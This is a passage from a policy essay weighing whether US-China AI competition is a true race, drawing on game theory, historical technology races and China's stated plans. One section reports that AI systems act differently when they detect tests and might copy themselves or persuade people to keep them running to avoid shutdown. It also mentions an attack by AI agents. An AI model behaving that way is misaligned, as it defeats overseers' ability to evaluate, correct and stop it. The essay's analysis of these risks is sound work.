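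Copying also makes AI more dangerous by putting dangerous capabilities into more hands. *The Great AI Game*, from oiip, an Austrian institute for international affairs, predicts that countries without leading AI companies will get AI that is good enough for their strategic needs. Many of them wouldn't be part of an agreement between the United States and China.

### A technology that may act against its developers

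Leading AI systems can often detect when someone is testing them, and Rendall and colleagues report that these systems sometimes change their behaviour as a result. A good test result is therefore less reassuring for AI than it was for nuclear weapons, because physicists could measure how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse without affecting how a bomb would behave.

NASA could pause crewed flights and rebuild its spacecraft after the Apollo 1 fire, but a sufficiently capable AI system might copy itself to other computers or persuade people to leave it running to avoid being stopped. It might also expect people to try to shut it down. Rendall and colleagues warn that each side could then have a reason to strike first, even if both would rather cooperate.

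This difference makes racing more dangerous, because developers in a hurry have less time to find out what their systems will do. It could also discourage racing, since a shared danger can give each competitor a reason to hold back if its rival does. But the danger can discourage them only if they believe in it, and a few years of apparently well-behaved systems could convince them that they had solved the problem.

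### Is AI really a race?

American leaders of both parties say that whoever leads in AI will gain a broad advantage. The AI Action Plan says the leader will set global standards and benefit economically and militarily. Senator Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, has warned that any country falling behind China in AI will fall behind in everything else.

Arbel and Tokson reject this view on military and economic grounds. New weapons have usually spread to every country able to build them, so a military lead is temporary. To win permanently, the leader would have to conquer its rival, destroy its ability to do AI research or frighten it into permanent submission. Arbel and Tokson think that officials who intend this should say so openly.

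Arbel and Tokson's economic argument is that AI products have weak network effects. A product doesn't become much more useful to each customer as others join, so customers can switch to a cheaper or more convenient model. They accept that AI able to improve itself could give its owner a lasting lead, but only if progress kept accelerating. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of chips and electricity to let rivals catch up.

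Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that very few technologies have been races in the sense that politicians mean. Karl Benz and Henry Ford got rich from cars, but Toyota and Tesla are now just as important, and the invention didn't change the balance of power. He thinks nuclear weapons were different because a country either has them or doesn't. He compares AI instead to the stealth bomber, where a country without the best one only has a slightly worse plane, unless an AI suddenly improves itself far beyond its rivals.

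Alexander also accuses some opponents of regulation of treating AI as an ordinary technology when someone raises a safety concern, but as a decisive one when someone proposes a delay. His own distinction is a little too sharp, though, because a race doesn't need a single threshold. The United States and the Soviet Union kept racing to build bigger bombs and better missiles for decades after both had the bomb.

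Part of this dispute is about what counts as a technology race. If it is any competition in which staying ahead is an advantage, AI is one, since even Arbel and Tokson think an American lead is worth having. They deny that such a lead would be permanent or worth pursuing whatever the sacrifice. The short leads of recent years support their argument for ordinary competition. The argument is weaker for self-improving AI, because nobody knows whether it would have diminishing returns. They add that deploying a superintelligence before anyone can control it would be reckless even for the winner.

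NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, offers a different objection. It argues that the United States and China compete because they want different world orders, and that China has often accepted the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the obligations. If so, the rivalry would continue even if American politicians stopped calling it a race, and an agreement would need good ways to check compliance.

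### Is China racing towards superintelligence?

China's published plans are mostly about using AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's most detailed national AI strategy, doesn't mention superintelligence or artificial general intelligence. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 says only that China will explore ways to develop general AI. But China does take AI seriously. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the plan mentions AI 52 times and that China wants to bring AI into 90 percent of the economy by 2030.

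Spending also suggests that China is not in an all-out race to build superintelligence. A state determined to build it first would probably gather its scarce computing power into one project, and Transformer found no sign that China has. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Rendall and colleagues also see less secrecy and weaker controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race. They note that the United States has allowed some sales of advanced chips to China, which would be strange if it believed it was in an all-out race.

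Chinese companies' goals are more ambitious than the government's plans. The leaders of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build artificial general intelligence. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese developers were pursuing AI that improves itself. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, said that by November Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training".

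Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, helps reconcile these facts. Chinese companies work on self-improving AI, but they have less computing power and think a sudden acceleration is still a long way off. Chinese officials seem to agree and worry more about political unrest, fake images of leaders and cyberattacks. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* also concludes that Chinese developers are racing in other directions, partly because they lack resources and partly because of government policy.

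Official concern about losing control of AI has grown. Xi Jinping mentioned the risk in July 2026, and state media covered the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In November an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theory journal, warned that rapidly improving AI could develop its own goals and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs points out that the article didn't call for slowing down. A few days later Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to "joint guardrails", but China's record of their meeting gives little detail.

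Published plans can't rule out a secret project. The Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons while expanding its programme to build them. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance of a secret Chinese superintelligence project, and that such a project would leave no public sign 70 percent of the time. Finding no sign should lower the 20 percent estimate only to about 15 percent. But a very large AI project would be harder to hide than a laboratory, because it would use chips that China's other developers badly need.

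On the public evidence, China is competing hard in AI and some of its companies hope to build systems that improve themselves, but its government doesn't appear to be running a crash programme to build superintelligence. That could change quickly if officials decided that superintelligence was close.

### Who gains from talking about a race?

American technology companies have used competition with China to argue against regulation since at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that limits on facial recognition could leave American firms behind. In 2024 opponents of a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models warned that it would help China take the lead. Their website had funding from Andreessen Horowitz, a technology investor.

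AI companies have also used the idea of an arms race to ask for money. Transformer cites a New Yorker report that in 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes the arms race idea as a valuable asset for American AI companies because it wins them support from their own government and possibly from others.

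These examples show that the companies benefit from the story, but it may still be true, and the companies may believe it. They also want different things from it. Anthropic's chief executive has called for tighter controls on chip exports to keep China behind, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says that America wins by sharing its technology. Critics have interests too, and Transformer discloses that its main funder has close links to Anthropic.

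People also change their minds. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win the "AI War". By November 2026 he ran AI at Meta, and Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...'* quotes him as doubting that people could keep control of AI that improves itself without limits. That warning is harder to explain as a sales pitch, since acting on it would slow his own company too.

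A better test of sincerity would be what companies ask for when their arguments conflict with their profits. A company whose only fear was losing to China would support costly security rules that kept its methods from Chinese spies. A company that mainly wanted fewer rules would mention China when opposing regulation but say little about its own security.

### How belief in a race can create one

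*An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) warned that talking about an AI race could be dangerous even without an actual race. The assurance game shows why. Suppose Chinese leaders think the United States is 60 percent likely to be careful, above the 50 percent needed for restraint in the earlier example. They then read an American plan that promises dominance and removes safety rules. If their estimate falls to 40 percent, they race, and American officials take this as confirmation of their fears.

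At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the opening line of the AI Action Plan made it very hard to argue for safety rules in China. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a similar "snowball effect" in trade, in which China responds to tighter US technology controls by looking for ways to put pressure on the United States, possibly including over Taiwan.

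Belief in a race can also survive evidence that the rival is behind. Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. But when Zilan Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. If no lead ever feels safe, fear of China will always be a reason not to slow down. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that many of the advantages people attribute to China matter less than they think. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but that doesn't make up for its shortage of advanced chips.

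To show that belief in a race had created one, researchers would need evidence that China sped up because of what Americans said or did. The best evidence would be internal documents giving that reason. A sudden change in Chinese plans soon after an American announcement would also help, particularly if no technical breakthrough happened at about the same time. Higher spending by Chinese companies as AI became more profitable would be weaker evidence, since they would probably spend more anyway.

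Americans have raced before because they overestimated a rival, as with the German bomb programme and the missile gap, so a mistaken belief can speed up the side that holds it. It is not yet as clear that American talk of a race has made China go faster. American alarm about Chinese AI began in 2017, after China announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, so the idea of a race was not purely an American invention.

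### What can a few cases show?

Three earlier technologies are too few to show how much each of the four variables matters. Even if each variable could only be high or low, there would be 16 combinations, and three technologies could cover at most three. The variables also tend to be correlated. States hide the technologies that matter most in war, so high military value often comes with low verifiability, and it is hard to tell which of the two caused a race.

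Famous races are also atypical. Suppose ten of 100 technological competitions ended in disaster. If historians studied all ten disasters but only one in ten of the others, they would cover 19 competitions and find a disaster rate of 53 percent instead of the true 10 percent. Alexander's examples of cars and computers are a useful correction because few people think of them as races.

Secrecy can also hide danger. The Soviet Union concealed the launch-pad explosion of 1960 for decades, and some near misses may still be unknown. Counting only known accidents could therefore make an open programme look more dangerous than a secret one that was actually worse.

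We also can't study a race that killed everyone. No nuclear war has happened in the 77 years since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, but even if the chance of one were 1 percent every year, the world would have had a 46 percent chance of avoiding it for that long. Rendall and colleagues worry that this record has made people too confident in nuclear deterrence. The record is even weaker evidence about whether the world would survive a race for superintelligence.

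For these reasons, we can't infer from the historical cases how likely an AI race is to end in disaster or which variable matters most. The cases are more reliable as evidence of what can happen, because one clear example is enough to show that. States can race against a rival that isn't racing, and people can make fatal mistakes under schedule pressure without any rival. Enemies can keep to a limit that each can check for itself, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with the ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

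Such a lesson carries over to AI only if the same mechanism is at work. The lesson about checking compliance with limits could apply to very large training runs, but it helps little with algorithms. The space programmes' experience of learning from accidents applies to faults that developers can correct, such as the badly secured tests of 2026, but it wouldn't apply to a system that its developers could no longer switch off.
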